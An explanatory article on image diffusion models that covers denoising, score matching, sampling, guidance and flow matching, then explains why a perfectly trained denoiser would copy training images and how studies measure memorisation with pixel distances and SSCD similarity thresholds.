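# Diffusion models for image synthesis: do they learn the data distribution or memorise training images?

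## How an image diffusion model is trained and sampled

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, borrowing ideas from thermodynamics. It drew wide attention after *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used it to generate images that matched or beat those of many rival methods. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and OpenAI's DALL·E all belong to this family.

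Developers train an image diffusion model on a finite set of images, then use it to generate images outside that set. The training images are samples from an unknown probability distribution, called the data distribution. A good model produces new samples from this distribution, while a poor one might only reproduce its training images. Trained models mostly produce new images and sometimes produce near-copies of training images, even though a model that could only reproduce its training images would best satisfy the training objective. Whether these models learn the distribution or memorise the images depends on details of training and sampling.

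### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Ho and colleagues set out the training recipe that later models adapt. They rescale the brightness values of each image, which run from 0 to 255, to the range from −1 to 1. The training program picks an image at random, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and draws a random number for every pixel from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then mixes image and noise:

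x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x is the clean image, ε is the noise, and a is the signal share, which falls from 1 for the clean image to 0 for pure noise. The two weights are square roots so that the variances add up to a constant. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the signal share is 0.9999 at the first noise level and about 0.00004 at the thousandth.

If a pixel has the value 0.5, the signal share is 0.64 and the noise draw is −1, then the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The network, or denoiser, receives the whole noisy image and the noise level, and estimates the noise in each pixel. If its estimate for this pixel is exactly −1, rearranging the mixing formula recovers the original value, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

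The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, noise levels and noise draws:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_noisy, a)‖²

After each round, gradient descent shifts the network's weights a little to lower this number, and the program starts again with new images and new noise.

A denoiser could instead estimate the clean image, since either quantity can be calculated from the other once the noisy image is known. The choice of target still changes how heavily each noise level counts in training. An error of 0.1 in the noise estimate becomes an error of 0.075 in the clean pixel at a signal share of 0.64, but about 1 at a signal share of 0.01. Ho and colleagues got worse pictures from predicting the clean image in their early experiments. They also dropped the noise-level weights derived from their probability theory, which reduced the influence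 of nearly clean images and focused training more on harder cases.

No network can get every pixel right, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Suppose the example pixel is 0.5 in half of all images and −0.5 in the other half, and the network has no other information. A noisy value of −0.2 could come from 0.5 with a noise draw of −1, or from −0.5 with a noise draw of 0.33. Small draws are more common than large ones, so the probabilities are about 39% and 61%, respectively. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average, −0.11, a value the pixel never has in any clean image. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that a denoiser trained on squared error converges to the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its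 probability. In a real image, the surrounding pixels narrow the possibilities greatly. If the average covers only the training set, sampling can only end at a training image.

### Why a denoiser reveals the score

To generate an image, a sampler needs the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more plausible. This direction, called the score, is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, so it points the way the density rises fastest. Nobody can compute it directly for photographs, because nobody has a formula for their density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that *score matching*, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005, avoids this problem by rewriting the error between the estimated and true scores so that the unknown true score drops out. According to *Generative Models* (2026), research on score matching and diffusion models then proceeded largely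 independently before researchers recognised how closely the two were connected.

The link is a statistical result known as Tweedie's formula. In its simplest version Gaussian noise with variance σ² has turned a clean image x into a noisy image y, and the formula reads:

average of x given y = y + σ² · score(y)

The proof starts from the density of y, which is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image x and weighted by that image's probability. The slope of a bump at y is its height times (x − y)/σ². The gradient of the log density is the sum of these slopes divided by the total density. This equals the average of (x − y)/σ² over the clean images that could have produced y, which is the formula rearranged. *Measurement Score-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) gives the form that samplers use, in which the score is the denoiser's output minus the noisy image, divided by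 σ². *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026) notes that the data distribution does not appear in the formula, so a denoiser trained on examples is enough to compute the score.

For a network that predicts noise, the score is the predicted noise divided by √(1 − a), with the sign reversed. The example pixel has a predicted noise of −1, so its score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The positive score means that a brighter pixel would be more probable, which fits a pixel that started at 0.5 and is now at −0.2.

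The score at a given noise level is that of the distribution of noisy images, and it approaches the score of the clean-image distribution as the noise shrinks. A trained network only estimates this score. Ho and Salimans (2022) note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that because the network is unconstrained, its output need not be the score of any probability density.

### Sampling

Sampling starts from a grid of pure Gaussian noise. Applying the denoiser only once would give a blurred average of all images, because pure noise is compatible with every one of them. The sampler therefore works in small steps. At each step, the denoiser predicts the clean image, and the sampler mixes this prediction with noise again at a slightly higher signal share. As the signal share rises, fewer images remain compatible with the noisy picture, so the predictions become sharper.

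The deterministic version, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced, reuses the predicted noise in the new mixture:

x_next = √a′ · x̂ + √(1 − a′) · ε̂

where x̂ is the predicted clean image, ε̂ the predicted noise and a′ the new signal share. The example pixel stands at −0.2 with a signal share of 0.64, a predicted clean value of 0.5 and a predicted noise of −1. A step to a signal share of 0.81 gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.436 × (−1), or about 0.014. If later predictions stay the same, the pixel climbs to 0.5 as the signal share approaches 1.

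Ho and colleagues' original sampler is random because it keeps only part of the predicted noise and replaces the rest with new random noise. For the same step, the pixel becomes 0.17 plus 0.33 times a new Gaussian number, which gives about 0.50 if that number is 1 and −0.16 if it is −1. The total amount of noise in the mixture is the same as before, but some of it is new, so two runs from an identical start diverge.

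Both samplers can use the same trained network. Song and colleagues showed that the training loss depends only on how noisy images look at each level, not on the path from one level to the next, so a sampler can skip most levels. Their deterministic version produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the original, which had needed around 20 hours to make 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on a single graphics card. When they varied the number of steps but kept the starting noise, the images kept the same broad features. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise alone determines the final image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) emphasises, so two models can be compared by giving them the same noise.

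### Flow matching

Many newer systems use flow matching, which restates the same idea with a simpler mixture. The noisy image lies on a straight line between image and noise, (1 − τ) · x + τ · ε, where τ runs from 0 to 1. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) describes the training target as the clean image minus the noise, which is the direction from noise to image along that line. For the example pixel this is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. At τ = 3/7 the mixture is −0.143, and adding 3/7 of 1.5 brings it back to 0.5. The mixture equals the earlier −0.2 divided by 1.4, because both contain signal and noise in the ratio 4 to 3. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) states that noise, clean image, score and direction of travel are equivalent targets in theory, and that Gaussian diffusion and flow matching differ in scale and in their schedule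 of signal and noise. Tweedie's formula applies to both, so the consequences of the averaging in the loss apply to flow matching too.

### Latents, networks and prompts

A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million colour values, and running a large network over all of them at every step takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the denoising into a compressed representation called the latent. They first train an autoencoder, in which one network shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers and another rebuilds the image from that grid. The diffusion model then learns to denoise these grids, and the second network turns the finished latent into an image. The training and sampling formulas are the same, with latent values in place of pixels. Stable Diffusion is based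 on this work.

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net as the denoiser. This network processes the image at progressively coarser resolutions and then works back up to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Large recent models tend to use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It cuts the latent into small patches and relates each patch to all the others. The blogger bili-sakura lists Stable Diffusion 3, with a denoiser of about 2 billion parameters, and FLUX.1-dev, with about 12 billion, among these models. The loss is the same for both architectures, though the choice between them may still affect copying.

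To follow a prompt, the denoiser needs the text as an additional input. A language network called a text encoder, usually trained beforehand, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. In Rombach and colleagues' design, the denoiser uses these vectors through cross-attention, which computes how relevant each vector is to each location in the latent and gives that location a mixture of the vectors weighted by relevance. Training uses pairs of images and captions, and the loss is still the squared error in the predicted noise. The model learns a separate distribution of images for each prompt.

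### Guidance

Conditioning on the prompt alone often gives images that match it loosely. Ho and Salimans strengthened the effect with classifier-free guidance. During training their program sometimes removes the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. They worked with class labels such as dog breeds, and text-to-image models do the same by occasionally replacing the caption with an empty string, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

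ε̂_guided = ε̂_without + g · (ε̂_with − ε̂_without)

The number g is the guidance scale. At g = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and at g = 0 it ignores the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write this with a weight w, where g = 1 + w.) Suppose the network predicts a noise of −0.8 for the example pixel without the prompt and −1 with it, which correspond to clean values of 0.35 and 0.5. With g = 5 the guided noise is −1.8 and the clean value is 1.1, which is far beyond both predictions and outside the range that a pixel can have.

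The formula is motivated by an earlier method that used an image classifier. An image is a good example of a prompt if a classifier would confidently match it to that prompt. Guidance uses the difference between the two noise predictions in place of such a classifier's gradient. In principle, this multiplies the probability of each image by the classifier's confidence raised to the power w. Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect with three overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. As they increase the guidance, each cloud shrinks and moves away from its neighbours.

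This is why guidance improves individual images but reduces their variety, and why it can promote copying. It also means that guided samples do not accurately represent the distribution the model has learned, even if that distribution matches the data perfectly. Most people see only guided samples, so their impression of how varied a model's images are may depend more on the guidance scale than on the training.

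### Measuring the results

Researchers usually score image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, they pass generated and real images through an image-recognition network and measure how far apart the two sets of outputs are in mean and covariance. A lower FID is better, and an FID of zero means the two sets of outputs have the same mean and covariance.

Ho and colleagues' model reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, compared with 13.51 when they kept the weights their theory prescribed. Both figures follow the standard practice of comparing generated images with the training images. Against the benchmark's separate test images, the better model scored 5.24. The standard comparison doesn't penalise copying, since a program that returned every training image exactly once would get a perfect score.

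### Which image generators use diffusion in 2026

Diffusion is no longer the only method in wide use, and for some of the most popular products the method is not public. The method is clearest for models whose weights anyone can download. A University of Virginia course guide describes FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, as a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching. Stable Diffusion 3 is also a diffusion transformer.

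OpenAI moved away from pure diffusion in 2025. In an addendum to the system card of its GPT-4o model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that DALL·E operates as a diffusion model, while the new image generator inside ChatGPT is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The best guess of the newsletter Interconnects was that GPT-4o first drafts the image this way and then passes the draft to a diffusion model for finishing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, released in spring 2026, used diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, and scheduled DALL·E 2 and 3 for retirement on 12 May. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms and does not mention how the model generates images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images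 2.6*, the November 2026 announcement of its newest image model, people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

Google also discloses little. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* says that the generator is based on the language model Gemini 3 Flash. It refers readers to that model's card for the architecture and does not mention diffusion.

Some developers openly combine autoregressive and diffusion methods. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-Image with downloadable weights. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that GLM-Image uses an autoregressive transformer with 9 billion parameters to determine the layout and a decoder with 7 billion parameters, based on a diffusion transformer, to fill in the detail. Findings about copying in diffusion models apply directly to FLUX and Stable Diffusion, but at most to the second stage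 of a hybrid such as GLM-Image. The first stage learns by a different objective and could memorise an image's composition differently.

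## Why perfect training would reproduce only the training images

For a finite training set, a short formula gives the denoiser that minimises the training loss. This denoiser, called the empirical optimum, can be computed without a neural network, and sampling with it returns the training images.

### The best possible denoiser

Let y be a noisy image, made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to one of n training images x₁, …, xₙ. (The mixture in the previous section takes this form after division by √a, with σ² = (1 − a)/a.) Gaussian noise can take any value, so any of the training images could have produced y, though some are much likelier sources than others. If the source was xᵢ, the probability density of y is proportional to

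exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the squared difference between the two images, summed over all their values.

The denoiser D has to return a single estimate D(y), whichever image was the source. Its loss at y is the sum, over all training images, of this density times the squared error ‖D(y) − xᵢ‖². The slope of that sum with respect to D(y) is zero at exactly one point:

D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

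Each weight wᵢ is the probability that xᵢ was the source of y, and the weights add up to 1. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du et al., 2023) proves the equivalent formula for the score. The derivation applies to each noise level separately, so the result does not depend on how heavily the loss counts each level, or on whether the network predicts the noise, the clean image or the flow-matching direction.

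Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, derive what the denoiser returns at very high and very low noise. As σ grows, every weight approaches 1/n, so the output approaches the average of the whole training set, whatever the input. As σ shrinks, the weight on the training image closest to y approaches 1, so the output approaches that image.

A single training image can have nearly all the probability of being the source of a noisy image, even when a person would still see only static. Suppose two training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, differ by 0.5 in each of their 3,072 values, and the noisy image is the first one plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2. Each value typically favours the correct image by a factor of only about 1.032, but these factors multiply, so all 3,072 values together favour it by roughly 10⁴² to 1.

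### A training set of two values

The smallest interesting training set has two "images" of one pixel each, with the values −1 and +1. For a noisy value x, the exponents in the two weights differ by 2x/σ², and the weighted average simplifies to

D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0. For a noisy value of 0.3, the formula gives:

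| Noise level σ | Weight on +1 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | over 0.999999 | almost exactly 1 |

The input is the same in every row, and it is closer to 0 than to 1. At σ = 2, it gives almost no information about which training value it came from, so the best estimate is near the average of the two. At σ = 0.2, the noise draw of −0.7 needed to reach the input from +1 is unlikely, but the draw of 1.3 needed from the other training value is so much less likely that the input almost certainly came from +1.

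The deterministic sampler described earlier scales the predicted noise down to the next noise level at each step. Starting from 0.3 at σ = 2, a step to σ = 1 gives 0.07 plus half of the remaining 0.23, or about 0.19. The value is still about 0.19 at σ = 0.5 and reaches 0.45 at σ = 0.2. The final step removes all the predicted noise and gives the denoiser's estimate, which differs from 1 by less than a billionth. Any positive starting value ends at +1, and any negative one ends at −1. A starting value of exactly 0 stays at 0, so no starting value leads to 0.5.

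With real images, too, the last step lands on the denoiser's estimate at very low noise, which is a training image. A stochastic sampler also ends at a training image. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* that sampling runs the noising process backwards, so with the exact score of the training set it has to end where that process began. Over many runs, such a sampler returns each training image equally often.

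The two-value example also shows when a sample settles on one of the training values. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) analyse the density of the noisy values, whose peaks satisfy D(x) = x. When σ is 1 or more, the only peak is at 0. Below 1 there are two peaks, which are at about ±0.88 when σ = 0.8 and move towards ±1 as the noise falls. The equation D(x) = x also describes how a magnet acquires a direction as it cools. With six training values in two clusters, they find two stages. The estimate first moves from the overall average to the average of one cluster, and only much later to a single training value.

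Captions make copying even easier. With a condition such as a class label, the best denoiser averages only over the training images that satisfy the condition, as Kaiser and Kollmann note. For text-to-image training, *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) assumes that each condition is distinct and belongs to one image, so the average includes only that image. Given a caption from the training set, the best denoiser therefore returns the matching image at every noise level, even from pure noise. The loss sets no target for captions outside the training set, so the result for those depends entirely on how the network interpolates between the captions it was trained on.

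### How many images would prevent copying

Sampling from a perfectly trained model always ends on a training image. This would matter little if the sampler settled on one only when the remaining noise was too faint to see, because stopping slightly early would give a new picture. Biroli and colleagues therefore calculated when the sampler settles on a single training image, an event they call the collapse.

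Their idealised data form two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, where d is the number of values in an image and s is the spread of each value within a cloud. The argument compares volumes. Noisy versions of one training image fill a ball whose volume grows as σᵈ. Noisy versions of every image the cloud could contain fill a volume that grows as (s² + σ²) to the power d/2. At low noise the n balls are small, separate islands, and an input inside one of them gives nearly all the weight to the image at its centre. At high noise the balls overlap and cover the whole cloud, so many images share the weight. The change happens when the total volume of the balls equals that of the cloud:

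n = (1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2)

For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this gives σ ≈ 12s, so the sampler settles on one training image while the noise is still 12 times as strong as the variation in the data. With 5 billion images, the ratio falls only to about 8. Delaying the collapse until the noise is as weak as the variation would take 2¹⁵³⁶ images, or about 10⁴⁶². With 10 values per image, 32 images would be enough. The required number grows exponentially with the dimension, so for images of this size the optimum can avoid copying only with an impossibly large training set.

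Biroli and colleagues describe their derivation as rigorous by the standards of theoretical physics, not as a mathematical proof, and they checked it on photographs. They trained networks on 2,000 small ImageNet pictures of pandas and seashores, and on 200 larger pictures from the LSUN collection. The sets had to be small because the networks could not otherwise fit the sharp score near the training images. At various points during sampling, they duplicated the half-finished picture and let the two copies continue with different random noise. The copies ended on the same training image only if they were made late in the process. The noise level at which this changed agreed well with their prediction from the entropy of the noisy data.

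*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extends the result to almost any data distribution. It treats denoising as guessing which training image produced the noisy input. Copying begins when the input carries more information about its source than the logarithm of the number of training images. Picking one image out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, and doubling the training set adds only one bit. In the Gaussian example above, a noisy image with σ = s carries 1,536 bits. The theory also covers denoisers that see only a patch of the image and so have less information to guess with.

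Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. This reduces the number of training images needed to delay the collapse, but that number is still exponential. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the exponent contains the dimension of the surface instead of the full image dimension. By the volume formula, even with only 30 independent directions of variation, delaying the collapse until the noise is a tenth as strong as the variation would require about 10³⁰ images. Hunt and colleagues cite extensive experiments in which the exact optimum failed to generalise on data of realistic dimension.

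A second argument also shows that only an enormous dataset would help. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure the distance between the training set and the true distribution by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the number of images grows as dᵈ, this distance shrinks to zero as the dimension d grows, because the training images cover the space so densely that copying them is as good as drawing new samples. If the number grows only as a fixed power of d, the distance stays above a positive constant. *Resolving Memorization in Empirical Diffusion Model for Manifold Data in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) shows that the distance for pure copying shrinks as n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training images and d is now the dimension of the surface the data lie on. At this rate,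 halving the distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many images.

### Why a perfect fit is harmful here

In much of machine learning, a perfect fit to the training data is no longer a bad sign. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can match every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new photographs. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that this does not carry over to diffusion models, because a model that has fully memorised its training images generates copies of them.

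The cat-and-dog network's training loss depends only on its outputs for a finite number of photographs. Many functions fit those photographs perfectly, and training can find one that also behaves sensibly on other images. In denoising, however, random noise spreads each training image over the whole space of possible pictures. The loss therefore covers every possible input, and only one function minimises it, so there is no other perfect fit that generalises better.

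The minimum loss is above zero. In the two-value example, the best denoiser still has an average squared error of about 0.45 at σ = 1. The training loss therefore can't be judged by how close it is to zero, as a classifier's can. A denoiser built from the true distribution would work well on new images, but its training loss would be higher than the copying formula's.

A model that reached the minimum of the training objective would reproduce only its training images, but a model can move some way towards that minimum without harm. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) distinguishes overfitting the training objective from memorising the samples, and cites evidence that models can do the first while still generating new images. Kaiser and Kollmann likewise found that strong image models denoise their training images better than unseen ones, mainly at intermediate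 noise levels. A model can do this without producing a verbatim copy of any training image.

### The optimum and the models people use

Trained models do not reach the optimum on large training sets. Gu and colleagues trained one standard model design on subsets of CIFAR-10, a benchmark set of tiny photographs. With 1,000 images and ten times the usual number of passes through the data, over 90% of the generated pictures were near-copies. With all 50,000 images and the usual training, they found no near-copies among 10,000 generated pictures. But the exact optimum for those 50,000 images would produce nothing but copies, and by the volume formula even a vastly larger set would hardly delay the copying. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that copying disappears in practice long before the number of images becomes exponentially large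 in the dimension.

The models must therefore miss the optimum, whether because of limited size, limited training or the kinds of function their architecture favours. But an arbitrary error would not produce good new pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann study a simple imperfect denoiser that treats each training point as a small Gaussian cloud. In their two-dimensional example, with points spaced around a circle, enough error blends the clouds together and the denoiser follows the circle more smoothly. Photographs are much further apart, so with narrow clouds the same error would give training images with added static, which are neither exact copies nor useful new images.

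*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that diffusion models often generate new images only when they have learned the score coarsely, and asks how an inaccurate score can still give high-quality samples. The training loss cannot explain this, because the formula that copies the training images has a lower loss than any alternative. What a model learns about images beyond its training set therefore depends on how its score differs from that formula.

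## What counts as memorising an image

The copying formula in the previous section returns training images exactly. Trained networks rarely do, because small errors change some pixels even when the image looks the same to a person. Researchers therefore have to decide how similar a generated image must be to a training image to count as a copy. Memorisation "has no unique operational definition", according to *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026), and researchers have applied the word to cases ranging from near-exact reproduction to a borrowed composition.

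### Near-exact copies and extraction

A strict definition comes from Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They call a training image x extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive x as an input can use the model to produce an image x̂ with

distance(x, x̂) ≤ δ

where δ is a chosen threshold. Without the condition on inputs the definition would be empty, because a procedure that already had the image could simply return it. The procedure may use the image's caption, and Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with training captions in order to study the worst case.

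Their distance is the root-mean-square difference between two images:

distance(a, b) = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here d is the number of colour values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a near-identical copy of her Wikipedia portrait, at a distance of 0.031. Carlini and colleagues set δ at 0.15 for this model. Every match within that distance was a near-copy on inspection, but by eye they also found 13 near-copies that were further away.

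Their second definition, eidetic memorisation, adds a limit on duplicates. An image is eidetically memorised with count k if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within δ of it. To count these images they lowered δ to 0.1, which still allows for JPEG compression and small changes in brightness or contrast. A low k makes the finding more serious, because a model that reproduces a picture found once among 160 million has retained it without the help of thousands of near-duplicates. Carlini and colleagues do not fix a value for k. They regard copying as less surprising when k is a large fraction of the data, though still a possible problem if someone holds the copyright.

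Successful extraction proves that the model can reproduce the image. Failure proves little, because another prompt or another random start might have worked.

### Blue skies and pixel distance

Pixel distance is an unreliable test of memorisation for plain images. When Carlini and colleagues searched the output of models trained on CIFAR-10 with a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many other photographs with blue skies. A real copy in the same experiment was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost all other training images. Any fixed threshold loose enough to include the copy would also include the sky.

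They therefore used a relative distance, which divides the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. The sky scores close to 2, the highest possible value, because its nearest training image is hardly closer than the rest. The copy scores about 0.7.

Gu and colleagues use a simpler test from a 2023 paper by Yoon and colleagues. A generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They chose one third because it agreed well with human judgement. The test correctly does not count the blue sky as a copy. But it also narrowly misses a copy at 0.07 whose second-nearest image is at 0.2, a ratio of 0.35. The looser test in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) would catch this copy, because it requires only that the second-nearest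 image be 1.5 times as far away as the nearest.

Duplicates cause a more serious error. If a photograph is in the training set twice, a near-copy of it has two equally close neighbours, so the ratio is about 1 and the test misses the copy. Models are most likely to copy duplicated images, so the ratio test is reliable only after researchers remove duplicates from the training set.

Relative distances do not fully solve the problem of plain images either. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 images with models trained on CIFAR-10 and looked at the ten with the lowest relative distance. Most were blurry and nearly monochrome, and reproduced no distinctive feature of the training images they matched.

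### Learned similarity scores

Pixel distance can also miss copies, since a small shift or crop changes almost every pixel. Many studies therefore use SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a neural network developed at Meta for content moderation and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022). The commonly used version converts an image into a list of 512 numbers. In training, the network learns to give similar lists to edited versions of the same image and different lists to different images. The score for a pair of images is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers compare a generated image with the training images and keep the highest score.

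Studies use different SSCD similarity thresholds. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) looked for copies above 0.5, while *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.7. SSCD's developers recommend 0.75 because 90% of matches at that threshold were correct on their benchmark. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) calls images above 0.9 memorised and those below 0.5 generalised, and puts those in between in neither group. A generated photograph scoring 0.65 would therefore be included in the 2023 study's search but would not count at 0.7 or 0.75.

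The intermediate range can contain most of a model's output. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies SSCD to 25,000 images from a model whose training set contained 100 pictures repeated 50 times each. It labels 2,881 of them memorised, 5,104 generalised and 17,015 ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous images as copies raises the share of copies from 12% to 80%. The researchers removed the ambiguous images before training and testing their detector, which probably made its task easier than it would be in practice.

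Rates also depend on what researchers count. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* counts a prompt as memorised if at least one of 20 generated images passes the threshold. If each image had an independent 5% chance of passing, 64% of prompts would count as memorised, compared with 5% of images. Other studies report the 95th percentile of the SSCD scores, the value that 5% of generated images exceed. Kriplani and colleagues point out that this figure can stay the same while copying falls. If 3% of a model's images are copies, removing all of them may hardly change the 95th percentile.

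The right threshold depends on the subject matter too. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) cites 0.6 as the threshold in earlier work on varied photographs. Its researchers raised it to 0.85 for their own models because all pictures of early embryos look alike. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large training dataset, reports scores of 0.91 and 0.92 for pairs of images with completely different titles and underlying data. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same threshold, unit of counting and kind of image.

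Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. They generate images from the captions of control images that the model has not memorised, and measure how similar these are to the controls. A candidate counts as memorised only if its similarity score is unusually high compared with the controls' scores. Of 61 supposedly memorised images from a Stable Diffusion benchmark, 36 met this standard, with the expected share of false positives limited to 5%. When they compared each image with random images instead, the procedure wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, because a picture made from a caption naturally resembles the image that the caption describes more than it resembles a random one.

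### Copying part of an image

Somepalli and colleagues found that when a Stable Diffusion prompt contains the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the results show one particular sofa from the training data, while the picture on the wall changes. Such cases are common in online shopping. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, explain that print-on-demand shops paste many designs onto the same product photograph, so the training set contains many images that are identical except for one region.

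The sofa picture may not count as a copy under a whole-image distance, because the wall art takes up much of the frame. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls such cases template verbatims. He distinguishes them from matching verbatims, which reproduce the image that belongs to the prompt's caption, and retrieval verbatims, which reproduce some other training image. To detect templates, he searches the training set for similar images and masks out the region that varies, such as a carpet whose colour changes, before measuring the distance. The method still missed plain copies that were cropped or slightly distorted.

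Later researchers have often used SSCD to separate the types. *Finding NeMo* (2024) labels a prompt from Webster's list of 500 as verbatim memorised if at least one of ten generated images scores above 0.7, and as template memorised otherwise. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), many prompts on the list produce degraded or unrelated images, and this rule would label those prompts as template memorised too.

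*Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer method, FB-Mem. It uses a segmentation program to divide the generated image and the training image into foreground and background. It then compares the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds using MS-SSIM, which scores similarity in brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. If the whole-image score reaches the threshold, FB-Mem reports verbatim memorisation. Otherwise it checks the foreground and then the background, and reports the first match. If neither matches, the image is not memorised. Di and colleagues separate the two regions because a copied background pattern usually does less harm than a copied character or artwork. If both regions match separately but the whole images do not, FB-Mem reports only foreground memorisation.

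To choose a similarity score, they labelled 1,500 generated images by hand. Given one template copy and one image that was not memorised, SSCD scored the template copy higher in about 99% of cases. But with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 from earlier studies, it classified only 66% of the labelled images correctly, because the thresholds were badly placed. SSCD was worse at telling verbatim copies from template copies. It ranked these pairs correctly in about 88% of cases, about as often as MS-SSIM, which was much faster.

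Di and colleagues also compared each generated image with all the known memorised images, not just the one paired with its prompt. When they generated 20 images per prompt, some prompts yielded copies of up to 17 different training images. A test that checks only the paired image would miss most of these copies.

### Traces without a copy

Membership is a weaker notion than memorisation, because every training image is a member whether or not the model can reproduce it. A model usually denoises its training images somewhat better than unseen ones, so membership inference can succeed for images that nobody can extract. Carlini and colleagues place a third goal, reconstruction, between extraction and membership inference. In reconstruction, someone who has part of a training image, such as a crop, tries to recover the rest.

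Majhi and Bagchi show that researchers can easily mistake a trace of the training set for copying. Their test measures whether generated images are closer to the training images than to comparable held-out images, then shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Counting how often the nearest image was a training image gave a positive result for seven of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, because those seven had overfitted enough to generate images closer to their training images without reproducing them. Counting only near-duplicates gave no positive results for the same 24, and both methods detected all four generators that did copy.

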